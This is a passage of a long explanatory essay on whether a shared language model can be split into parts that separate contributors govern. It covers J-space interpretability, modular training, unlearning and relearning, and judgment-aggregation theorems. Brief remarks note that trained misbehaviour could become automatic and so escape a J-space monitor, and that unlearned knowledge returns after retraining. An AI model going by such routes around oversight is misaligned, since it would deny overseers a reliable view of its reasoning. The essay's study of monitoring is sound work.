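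Accuracy on questions that need two steps fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the researchers did this over the widest range of layers. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Among fourteen tasks, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a review is positive, spotting ungrammatical sentences and finding answers in a given passage. On summaries, translation, analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher, it did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unmodified model.

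So the machinery for silent reasoning is partly separable from the machinery for fluent text. But a double dissociation would also require removing the automatic processing while leaving the reasoning intact, which is hard to imagine when both use the same layers. The tasks that suffered may also be more fragile than the others.

A narrower experiment answers part of that objection. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read the question. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks depended on the passage's language, and the model did both correctly before the swap, but only the author question drew on the J-space for that fact.

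Another test shows information moving into the J-space when a question requires it. Models track the number of characters in a line so they can break it at the right place. While the model did only this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the forties for the sixties there did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

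This limits what an overseer could learn by watching the J-space. The drug maker's trial results might affect the wording of a dosage recommendation through habits the model learned in training, without appearing in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that misbehaviour could become automatic, and so not appear in the J-space, if training rewarded it often enough.

The boundary also doesn't match the division between knowledge and reasoning. The model without its J-space also did badly on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, although it could still pick the right fact from a list. Even if a contributor considers its records plain knowledge, the model may need the J-space to recall them in its own words.

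On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space hurt the model much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text serves the function that the J-space otherwise would. This is encouraging for those who want to divide thinking outside the network, because it suggests that written steps can carry intermediate results and not only explanations.

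### Why owners would have to share the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time, and the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one of the answers.

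Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the lens before the swap.

The network's wiring also suggests that many parts read from the J-space. In the middle layers, the feed-forward steps amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads copies J-space contents from one token to later ones. In one experiment, the model had to report a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations. It succeeded in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off the 1% of heads that were best at this copying. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower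 the success rate.

This counts against giving each contributor its own share of the reasoning. Once "the new drug halves the enzyme's activity" is in the J-space, steps shaped by the hospital group's records can use it, and so can steps shaped by public text. The drug maker may be able to control whether the fact gets in, but not which steps use it afterwards.

The J-space also has little room for several owners' thoughts at once. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present in the J-space at once, and one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category such as animals, nearly the whole list was present within a few words, including words the model had not yet read. A new category replaced the old one almost immediately. The J-space seems to hold one subject at a time, which suits the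 doctor's question but leaves no obvious place for two separate lines of reasoning.

Global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in people, inspired the study. It describes the brain as many specialised systems that work in parallel and largely in isolation, plus a small shared workspace. Information in the workspace is available to all of the systems, which is why people can talk about it and reason with it. This arrangement is rather like a federation whose separate members share one forum. Gurnee and colleagues found something like the workspace in their models, but they acknowledge that they did not show that the rest of the network consists of separate specialists. They also take no position on whether the models have experiences.

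*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In one response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, ask whether there is a single workspace. The J-lens picks out directions because they influence what the model might say. Some directions might have this influence through the mechanisms for arithmetic and others through the mechanisms for creative writing, with little contact between the two. The directions would then share similar properties without forming one connected stream of thought. The limited capacity and the copying heads both suggest a single stream, but the four find this evidence inconclusive.

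The answer matters a lot to the contributors because, if reasoning about medicines and reasoning about contracts used different mechanisms, it might be possible to govern them separately. The natural test would be to look for a double dissociation between reasoning about two subjects, using the same kinds of question for both. Finding one would help the hospital group and the drug maker less than other pairs of contributors, because their data are about the same subject.

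Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a "suitably partitioned model" could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the two hemispheres of a patient after surgery to separate them. Each contributor might then own one J-space. But to answer the doctor, one J-space would have to send something to the other, and the combined thought would arise on the receiving side. The drug maker would again have to choose what to disclose, as it does when separate models exchange text.

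### Gaps in the lens and a partial replication

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. A drug compound's name probably takes several, so the lens might show fragments of it or nothing. Its output is also an unstructured list. If "enzyme", "half" and "heart" appear together, a reader can't tell which drug slows the enzyme or whether the model has connected the enzyme to the heart medicine. Some lists make no sense to people, and in roughly the first third of the layers nearly all are noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such contents or the lens fails to detect them. They also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space or explain how anything gets into it.

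The main independent check comes from Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. With two junior researchers, he repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using an average over only 25 short texts. He reports that the core claims held up and finds the evidence for a working memory convincing. But swapping concepts only weakly changed what the model reported, and instructions to think about something worked moderately well. The tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be because his team made errors or because the model was weaker.

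The two-step questions matter most here. Nanda considers a simpler explanation, that the model skips the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris directly. If so, swapping the answer should work as well as swapping the country. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which counts against the simpler explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and involved pairs, such as France and Paris, that lie close together in the model. Still, the evidence that silent reasoning passes through a shared space is much stronger for Anthropic's models than for open ones.

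His team also found, as the original study had not, that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in Qwen's J-space when a sentence was ambiguous. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," the model normally recognised the joke. When the researchers pushed the activations away from those tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The finding is preliminary, and the researchers chose this example for illustration. If it holds up, some of what passes through the J-space is a way of handling a question rather than a fact from anyone's data, so neither contributor would have an obvious claim to it.

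### Memorised text and general skills in the weights

The J-lens works on activations. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looks for a similar boundary in the weights, using curvature, which measures how sharply the model's average error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

Suppose changing one component raises the error by 0.1 on each of 10,000 texts, while changing another raises it by 10 on a single memorised text and has no effect on the rest. The average rise is 0.1 for the first component and 0.001 for the second. A component that many texts share therefore has high curvature, while one that serves a single memorised passage looks almost flat, even though it is essential for that passage.

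Calculating the full curvature of a large network is impractical, so the researchers use K-FAC, which approximates the full table of curvatures for each weight matrix with two far smaller tables. One is built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The researchers rewrite the weights in terms of the main directions of both tables and sort the resulting components from high to low curvature. They can then edit the model by removing the components in part of that range.

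Different abilities depended on different parts of that range. Arithmetic, surprisingly, relied on components much like those used for memorised text, but logical reasoning relied on dissimilar ones. Removing the components for memorised text should therefore damage arithmetic more than logic. The researchers caution that some low-curvature components may hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised or narrowly useful patterns.

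This bears on OpenMined's untested hypothesis that engineers can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to one source. Unpublished trial results would probably leave components that matter for few texts, so those components should have low curvature. But the hospital group's dangerous blood level is just as rare, so its components would have low curvature too. Curvature may help to distinguish rare facts from widely used skills, but it doesn't show who contributed a fact.

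Arithmetic complicates the plan of giving everyone a shared core that reasons and keeping all the facts outside it. The core would need to do sums such as doubling 1.6. If a network does sums with machinery similar to what it uses to recall memorised text, a core without that machinery might follow the logic of a drug interaction but get the number wrong.

### What the two contributors could fence off

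The doctor's answer has several ingredients, and they differ in how well one contributor could control them.

| Ingredient | Could one contributor fence it off? |
|---|---|
| The blood level at which the heart medicine becomes dangerous | Yes, if only the hospital group's module or model learned it |
| How much the new drug slows the enzyme | Yes, until it enters a shared computation |
| How medicines build up when the body clears them slowly | No, because public text teaches it and both contributors need it |
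| The calculation from 1.6 to 3.2 | No, but software could do it under rules that both approve |
| "The heart medicine will build up" | No, except by keeping one of the facts out |

The second row depends on timing. According to Nanda, a model reading "Michael Jordan" probably retrieves much of its stored information about him, including basketball and Chicago, at the word "Jordan", before it reads the rest of the sentence. If the drug maker's compound works the same way, its name will bring up the trial results whether the rest of the question is about patient safety or about how to copy the drug. A rule based on what the reasoning needs would then apply too late. The drug maker would have to switch its module on or off before the model reads the question, based on who is asking.

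Once the module is on, the drug maker also can't limit its use to a single step. Attention lets a model draw on activations from any earlier token, so a result it retrieved for the doctor's first question may still affect its answer to the fifth. The simplest boundary would therefore be a whole conversation, with the module on or off throughout.

The hospital group faces the same choice about its records. If a question needs facts from both contributors, they would have to agree before the model starts, because once the model has combined their facts, either of them can withhold only the answer.

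## Whether training preserves or erases the boundaries between parts

An agreement about when to switch a module on is useful only if the module still holds the same knowledge after the next round of training. Developers often keep training a model after building it, and each update could move some of the drug maker's trial results into parameters that everyone uses. The five views also disagree about whether training favours, tolerates or dissolves boundaries between parts.

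Ordinary training changes a parameter whenever the change reduces the error, even if the change links two functions that somebody wanted to separate. If the hospital group's part of a layer could predict a word slightly better by using one number from the drug maker's part, training would strengthen that connection. But linking functions that can't help each other doesn't reduce the error, so some separation can arise by accident.

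*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) trained small image classifiers, removed their weakest connections and divided the neurons into four groups with as few links between groups as possible. The trained networks often divided more cleanly than all 320 versions with shuffled weights, but they were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Goals that change in a modular way

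In 2005, Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of small logic circuits. The simulation made random changes to a population of circuits and kept those that came closest to computing a chosen function of four inputs. One such function was (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

With this goal alone, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear parts. The researchers then switched every 20 generations between this goal and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). The circuits now evolved one module for each XOR and another piece to combine the results. Both goals use the same two XOR results, so a modular circuit has to change only its last step after each switch, while one without clear parts has to change much more. The researchers got similar results with small neural networks that recognised patterns.

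*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that if the goal stays constant, even a network that starts out modular rapidly evolves connections that reduce its modularity and increase its fitness. This suggests that normal training could erode modules built into a neural network, though the evidence comes from simulations that used random changes and selection instead of gradients.

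Changing goals also do not always increase modularity. In the simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets never did so under any settings the researchers chose. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes another route to modularity, in which one set of genes has to produce new activity patterns in some conditions while preserving old ones in others.

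Language models resemble both cases. Training always aims to lower the average error on batches of text that mix many subjects, which is like having a constant goal. But the same parameters must also produce very different outputs in different contexts, which is closer to the second route. We therefore can't infer from the biology what a large model will do. GRAM's training is closer to varying goals because it sometimes switches on a random module while the core learns, so the core has to work in several combinations.

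Other pressures can create clusters. Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing*, gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections, which produced visible modules on many simple tasks. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, increased modularity much more than penalties on the weights did.

### Modules without assigned jobs

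Engineers could also give a network modules and let training decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this on about 20,000 small models in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* They generated the data themselves, so they knew in advance how the work should be divided among the modules. In the simplest task, each example had two numbers and a label for the rule that combined them. Rule 1 might be 2x₁ + x₂, and rule 2 might be x₁ − 3x₂. Ideally, each module would learn one rule.

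They compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules
- a modular network that chose its modules using the whole input
- a modular network that chose them using only the rule's label
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned each rule its own module

The last design performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. Separate parts can therefore improve a model as well as make it easier to govern. But the networks that had to learn the division only slightly outperformed the undivided network. When there were few rules, the undivided network often did about as well, and sometimes better.

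The main problem was collapse, in which some modules go unused and others handle several rules. Mittal and colleagues measured the worst case with

C_W = 1 − R · min p(m)

R is the number of rules, which equals the number of modules, and p(m) is how often the network uses module m. With four modules that each handle a quarter of the examples, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If one module is never used, the score is 1. Collapse got worse as the number of rules rose to 32. The modular networks were capable of perfect specialisation, but training all the parts together on the final error didn't produce it.

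*Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) describes a common explanation. A module that the network happens to choose slightly more often gets more training, becomes better, and is chosen even more. The paper's method avoids this by repeatedly searching for the best modules for each example and then training those modules for many steps. In a small language model that used one of 15 modules for each word, the modules specialised in contexts such as numerals, the beginnings of sentences and the word "the". These divisions help predict text, but they would not help the drug maker, whose trial results contain all three.

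### A reward for separate clusters

A more direct approach is to reward separation during training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, sorted the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into clusters and calculated how much of the matrix's weight stays within them:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

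Suppose a matrix connects two inputs to two outputs, with weights of 3 inside the two clusters and 1 between them. Then C, the share of the total squared weight that lies inside the clusters, is (9 + 9) / (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.9. Random weights would give about 0.5 with two clusters. In a network trained normally to classify images, the best division found gave only 0.6.

They then added a reward for a high C to the training objective. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly even though all its components became completely clusterable. In the image classifier, circuits (the sets of parameters the network needs for one class of image) were on average 61% larger without the reward than with it. The reward discouraged only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so removing those alone can't explain the difference.

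However, the clusters did not become more specialised. In the image classifier, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the normal network also specialised in particular classes. When the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma on chemistry questions, hardly any clusters specialised in a category of question, with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse. An earlier paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, was more optimistic, but Golechha withdrew it in July 2025. The newer paper concludes that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

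Two clusters with no connections between them can still both contribute to every answer, because their outputs are added together in the residual stream. Limiting connections within a layer therefore doesn't give each contributor its own function. Gradient routing avoids this problem by controlling which data each part learns from.

### The cost of a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went much further in limiting connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

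They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

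On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In ablation tests, switching off everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, and switching off only the circuit severely damaged it.

These tests show that a circuit is sufficient and necessary for its task, but not that it is separable. Another task might use some of the same nodes, and switching off the circuit would then damage both. Gao and colleagues found that circuits for more complex tasks still included nodes that did other jobs, though this overlap was much smaller than in ordinary models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

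Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models with the same ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits simpler and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

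The extra computing needed to keep parts separate seems to depend on how finely engineers divide the network. Isolating biology in one part of a model added about 5% to the computing in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. The hospital group and the drug maker need two large modules with known contents, not a diagram of every connection, so coarser separation, which takes less computing, suits them better.

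### Removed abilities that come back

If training doesn't create a boundary, engineers can try to remove an ability afterwards by unlearning. But brief retraining brought back almost everything that one unlearning method, MaxEnt, had removed, and other methods have the same weakness.

In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0% on a set of facts after unlearning. Retraining it on a small portion of those facts brought back much of its knowledge of the others. In most of the models tested, even harmless retraining restored some of the unlearned knowledge.

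The paper's explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it. Unlearning may add a counterweight to the parameters that hold a fact, and any later training that weakens the counterweight will reveal the fact again. An auditor who only asked the model questions would not notice that the suppressed fact was still there.

More recent results are similar. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood brief retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover the removed content during later training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. A model that had never learned the content should not gain it from such training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) covers work that also concluded that current methods mostly obscure knowledge.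 One proposed cause it describes is that some methods leave the model so that small changes to its weights are enough to undo the unlearning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that training the model to tolerate such small changes helped inconsistently. The paper's own combination of techniques substantially reduced how much came back after retraining, but did not eliminate it.

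The drug maker's risk depends on who can retrain the model. A rival that can only ask it questions through an interface can't, but if the hospital group holds the weights, it could accidentally bring back the trial results in a routine update. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* offers a partial solution for this case. Its method produces a change to the weights that engineers can save and reapply. Reapplying it lowered the model's score on the removed subject even after the researchers had retrained the model on that subject. But whoever holds the weights has to reapply the change after every update.

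### Later training and built-in boundaries

Built-in modules have an advantage because the rest of the network may never have learned what they hold. In the gradient-routing experiments, the model relearned removed subjects much more slowly than it did after unlearning. But those experiments retrained the model after removing the module, and updating the model while the module is still in use raises a different problem.

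A later round of training without gradient routing changes the core as well as the module. When the drug maker withdraws and engineers delete its module, part of what the model learned in that round remains in the core, even if the original boundary was perfect.

Knowledge can also leak through the training text. To teach a model to be helpful, developers often train it on example answers that it or another model wrote. If the drug maker's module was on when those answers were written, they may contain facts from the trial results, and training on them would teach those facts to the core. Labels that identify only the drug maker's original documents would not cover these answers.

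There is little direct evidence of how much of either kind of leakage occurs, because the GRAM experiments stopped before this kind of later training. Engineers could continue the routing through every stage, but that requires reliable labels for all later data. They could instead freeze the core and train only the modules, but that prevents improvements to the shared core, including its ability to combine facts from different modules.

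### A test for misplaced abilities

Since boundaries can fail quietly, contributors would need a way to check them. An informal proposal for "zoned" AI systems describes one. In a zoned system, each kind of cognitive operation, such as planning, would take place only in a designated module, where engineers could monitor it and undo changes to it. An operation that appears elsewhere is a breach. The proposal accepts that ordinary training would cause breaches by default, and that nobody can define an operation such as planning well enough to recognise every instance. It therefore tests what a suspicious piece of a network can do:

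1. Build a second zoned network that performs some task, and remove the ability in question from it.
2. Take the suspicious piece from the original network and wrap it in a shallow network that can translate its inputs and outputs.
3. Insert the wrapped piece into the second network and train only the wrapper.
4. If the second network can do its task again, count this as a breach.

Checking every piece this way would take a lot of computation, so a third system would learn to predict which pieces are likely to fail and send only those to the full test.

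The drug maker could use the same idea to test for knowledge instead of an operation, by checking whether the core has learned the company's trial results. Engineers would wrap a layer of the core, attach it to a model that had never seen those results, and ask about the compound.

A positive result could have several causes, so the test needs controls. The wrapper might learn the answers by itself, which would be easy if the secret were a single number. Engineers would therefore have to train the wrapper on some facts about the compound and test it on others, as *Erase or Hide?* did with its retraining. They should also repeat the test with a matching layer from a core that never had access to the trial results. If the wrapped layer answers 70% of the questions it was not trained on and the matching layer answers 65%, at most five percentage points can count as evidence of leakage, because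 ordinary pharmacology explains the rest.

The second network must also lack the ability entirely. If engineers had removed it by unlearning, the wrapper might learn to send signals that reactivate what remains of it in the second network, and the test would wrongly attribute the ability to the piece being tested. A network trained without the relevant data is much safer. Leaving out the data is practical for trial results, but harder for planning, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

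Even a well-controlled positive result shows only that the piece contains something another network can use. The original network may not use it, just as Saha and colleagues' networks did not use some of the information that could be read from them. This hardly matters to a drug maker worried about theft, because a rival could extract the information anyway, but it matters more to someone checking whether a model is planning outside its planning module.

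A negative result is weaker evidence, because the wrapper may be too simple to translate between two networks that represent the same fact along different directions. *FlexOlmo* needed a common frozen model to make separately trained experts work well together, so the test would probably work best if both networks started from the same parameters. The ability might also be spread over several pieces, none of which is enough alone. The proposal explicitly allows for many false negatives, but no experiment has tested it, so nobody knows how many breaches it would miss.

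## Whether governing each part governs the whole

Suppose tests showed that the hospital group and the drug maker each have a separate part of the model, that later training hasn't blurred the boundary, and that neither can override the other's rules. The last question on which the five views differ is whether rules over the parts would then add up to control over what the system concludes. Economists and philosophers have studied a similar question in committees and courts, where the members are certainly separate. Even there, sensible rules for combining the members' judgments can produce a group that contradicts itself.

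### Three votes and a contradiction

Suppose the hospital group, the drug maker and a regulator each appoint one member to a panel, which has to rule on two claims:

- p: the new drug slows the liver enzyme.
- q: the enzyme clears most of the heart medicine.

All three members agree that the heart medicine will build up exactly when both claims are true. They vote as follows:

| Member | p | q | p and q |
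|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drug maker | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the panel accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". It warns the doctor if it votes on p and q separately and derives the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) treats it as a general problem, called the discursive dilemma. In one example, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each supports the sacrifice if and only if they think the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so a majority accepts every point, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

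Majority voting is not the only culprit. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgments can meet three conditions and always produce conclusions that are complete (for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The conditions are:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for any mix of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
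2. Anonymity: if the members swap opinions with one another, the result stays the same.
3. Systematicity: the rule treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same ruling.

In the table, p, q and "not both p and q" each have two supporters on the panel of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the panel must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction.

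A federation breaks two of these conditions by design. The drug maker's opinion about its own compound should count for more than the regulator's, which violates anonymity, and different parties decide different claims, which violates systematicity. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a federation. But dividing authority by subject can itself lead to a contradiction.

### Authority over single claims

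Suppose the doctor asks about one patient, and the system has to settle two claims:

- a: she clears drugs slowly.
- b: the new drug will reach a harmful level in her blood.

The hospital group has the patient's test results, so it decides whether a is true. The drug maker ran the trials, so it decides whether b is true. Both accept that a implies b.

| | a | b | a implies b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
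| Drug maker's opinion | No | No | Yes |
| Ruling | Yes, because the hospital group decides | No, because the drug maker decides | Yes, because both agree |

The drug maker assumes she is a typical patient, so its opinions are consistent with each other, and so are the hospital group's. But the rulings contradict each other, even though both contributors kept to their own subjects and nobody broke a rule. According to the rulings, she clears drugs slowly, slow clearance leads to a harmful drug level, and the level will not be harmful.

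Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that such clashes are unavoidable in general. Their result extends a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In their version of his example, Lewd wants to read a scandalous novel, and Prude would rather neither of them did. Both want Prude to read it if Lewd does. Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude's disgust, and Prude wants to know what Lewd is exposed to. If each decides about his own reading and the society respects what both want, its wishes contradict one another just as the rulings about the patient do.

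Their theorem has three conditions. The rule must work for any mix of complete and consistent opinions, at least two parties must each have the final say on at least one claim, and the group must accept whatever everyone accepts. No rule that always gives consistent results can meet all three if the claims are connected. Two claims p and q are connected if there is a version of each, p\* and q\* (the claim or its negation), and a set Y of other claims such that

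Y with p\* is consistent, Y with q\* is consistent, but Y with both is not.

In the patient's case, p\* is a, q\* is "not b", and Y contains only "a implies b". The proof uses the same kind of table for any connected pair. One party believes p\* and Y, and the other believes q\* and Y. Respecting both parties' authority and their agreement on Y produces the contradiction.

Limiting each contributor to a veto over rulings on its subject doesn't help much. If the system must accept either b or "not b", a drug maker that can veto both can choose one by vetoing the other. A quorum that gives each contributor a veto therefore avoids the contradiction only if the system may decline to rule, which leaves the doctor without an answer.

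Dietrich and List show that a clash with unanimity can also arise when authority is divided more naturally than in the example. There, the drug maker rules on b, which depends on how fast the patient clears drugs, and it doesn't know that. It would be more natural for the drug maker to rule on whether a implies b, and for software to work out b from the two rulings. But suppose the hospital group believes that the patient clears drugs slowly but that this doesn't matter for the new drug. The drug maker knows that it matters but believes that she clears drugs normally. Both think the level will be safe, yet their rulings on their own subjects together imply that it will be harmful.

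Here the system should probably overrule what both contributors believe. Each is wrong about b only because it lacks the other's fact, and they built the system to combine such facts. But the result depends on every ruling being right. If each contributor's ruling has an independent 90% chance of being right, both rulings are right 81% of the time, and five such rulings are all right only 59% of the time. Dietrich and List leave open whether a group tracks the truth better by respecting its experts or its unanimous opinions, because the answer depends on how competent the members are and how independently they judge.

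### Ways out and what they cost

The contributors could settle claims in a fixed order. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls one version of this the priority-to-the-past rule. The group takes the claims one at a time and accepts each initial ruling unless earlier rulings already settle the matter, in which case it accepts what they imply. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order. For the patient, the first two rulings determine the third:

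| Settled first | What follows | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| a, and "a implies b" | b | The drug will reach a harmful level |
| "Not b", and "a implies b" | Not a | The drug is safe, and she clears drugs normally |
| a, and "not b" | a doesn't imply b | The drug is safe, although she clears drugs slowly |

The contributors' opinions are the same in every row, so whoever sets the order chooses the answer. List shows that a contributor can also benefit from lying. Suppose the group takes "a implies b" first, then a, then b. If everyone is honest, the group accepts b, which the drug maker rejects. If the drug maker pretends to doubt that a implies b, the two no longer agree on that claim, so the group doesn't accept it. The earlier decisions then don't settle b, and the drug maker can rule that the level will be safe.

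A fixed order is easier to defend when it puts the more basic claims first. A test of how fast the patient clears drugs seems more basic than a prediction about a drug she hasn't taken. But as List and Pettit point out, people often disagree about what counts as a premise. If she had already taken the drug and her blood level of it was low, that would be a reason to doubt the clearance test.

Dietrich and List also prove that the conflict disappears if just one party defers to the others on their subjects. If the drug maker accepts the hospital group's word on a, its own belief that a implies b commits it to b. A sensible colleague would defer in this way, but no rule can guarantee it. Alternatively, one party could avoid positions that might conflict with another's ruling. The drug maker could still rule "not b", but it would have to stop asserting that a implies b. The system would then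 lose the link the doctor needs between the two contributors' knowledge.

Authority can also be safe if the subjects are unrelated, which Dietrich and List compare to people each living on their own desert island. GRAM's modules for virology and Lisp code come close to this, but the doctor's question always connects the hospital group's subject with the drug maker's. Finally, the contributors could agree to give up their authority whenever it leads to a conflict. The drug maker would then decide b, except when its decision contradicts what follows from the other rulings, which is when the decision matters most.

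List and Pettit consider requiring a larger majority. If k is the number of claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, a rule that requires more than (k − 1)/k of the members to agree never produces a contradiction. The panel of three votes on three claims, so more than two thirds of its members must agree, which means all three. No claim in its table has three supporters, so the panel would reach no conclusion.

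### From committees to modules

These theorems are about groups whose members accept or reject claims. A module only adds numbers to a vector, so applying the theorems to modules requires three assumptions.

One simplification is that each module has opinions. Engineers could define these by running the core with only that module switched on and recording the answers. List similarly allows a group's attitude to a claim to be the majority's verdict, without any "group mind". Requiring each opinion to be yes or no is a bigger simplification. List considers this more plausible for claims about what should be done than for factual claims, and notes that the model could be extended to degrees of belief.

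Probabilities wouldn't remove the conflict, though. Suppose the hospital group puts the chance of a at 90%, and both it and the drug maker put the chance of b at 95% if a is true. Then b must be at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% likely, which contradicts the drug maker's own estimate of 10% for b.

Governing each part governs the whole only if authority over a claim also determines the system's answer. Neither GRAM nor *FlexOlmo* works this way. The drug maker can decide whether its expert runs, but not what answer the model gives when it does, because the model adds the experts' outputs together. The answer then depends on how the router weights the experts, not on who has authority over the claim. Suppose the hospital group's expert raises the score of the word "harmful" by 3 and the drug maker's lowers it by 2. If the router weights them equally, the total is positive and the model outputs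 a warning for the doctor. With the shares from the earlier example (0.24 for the hospital group and 0.67 for the drug maker), the total is 0.24 × 3 − 0.67 × 2 = −0.62, and the model's output describes the drug as safe.

The remaining assumption is that any mix of opinions can occur, though modules trained around the same core may agree more often than two companies would. The theorems show that conflicts are possible, but not how common they are.

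The theorems therefore apply most directly when contributors divide the thinking among separate calls, because each model then returns a statement that the others can check. Inside a network, the contributors' parts may disagree in the same way without ever producing a contradiction, and the doctor would get one fluent answer with no sign of the conflict.

### Who governs the shared core

In the patient's case, both contributors accept that slow clearance leads to a harmful level. This is general pharmacology, so the model would probably learn it from public text and store it in the shared core. Whoever governs the core therefore influences the step that connects the two contributors' claims. If the core were retrained and no longer applied that step reliably, the answer could be different even though neither contributor had changed its part.

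The core is also most of the network. In GRAM's experiment with four sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues made the core's feed-forward steps ten times as wide as each module's. The core's attention steps matter especially because they combine facts that the model retrieved at different words. The hospital group's module might supply a fact at the name of the heart medicine, and the drug maker's module might supply another at the name of the compound, but the model could not combine them without attention.

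The frozen public model in *FlexOlmo* protects the owners from each other, but it ties them all to one version of the core. If the core's governor later improved it, the owners' old experts might no longer work well with the new version, and every owner might have to train again. The governor could update the core anyway and leave the owners with experts that work poorly, or the owners could block improvements for everyone.

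The router is a separate source of power because each owner trains its own row of it and could make that row larger to attract more of the computation. In the earlier example, the scores were 2 for the drug maker's expert, 1 for the hospital group's and 0 for the public one. If the hospital group doubled its row, its score would rise to 2, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.47, and the drug maker's share would fall from 0.67 to 0.47.

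There is also the small amount, or bias, that *FlexOlmo* subtracts from every private expert's score. The router chooses a private expert i over the public one only if

r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

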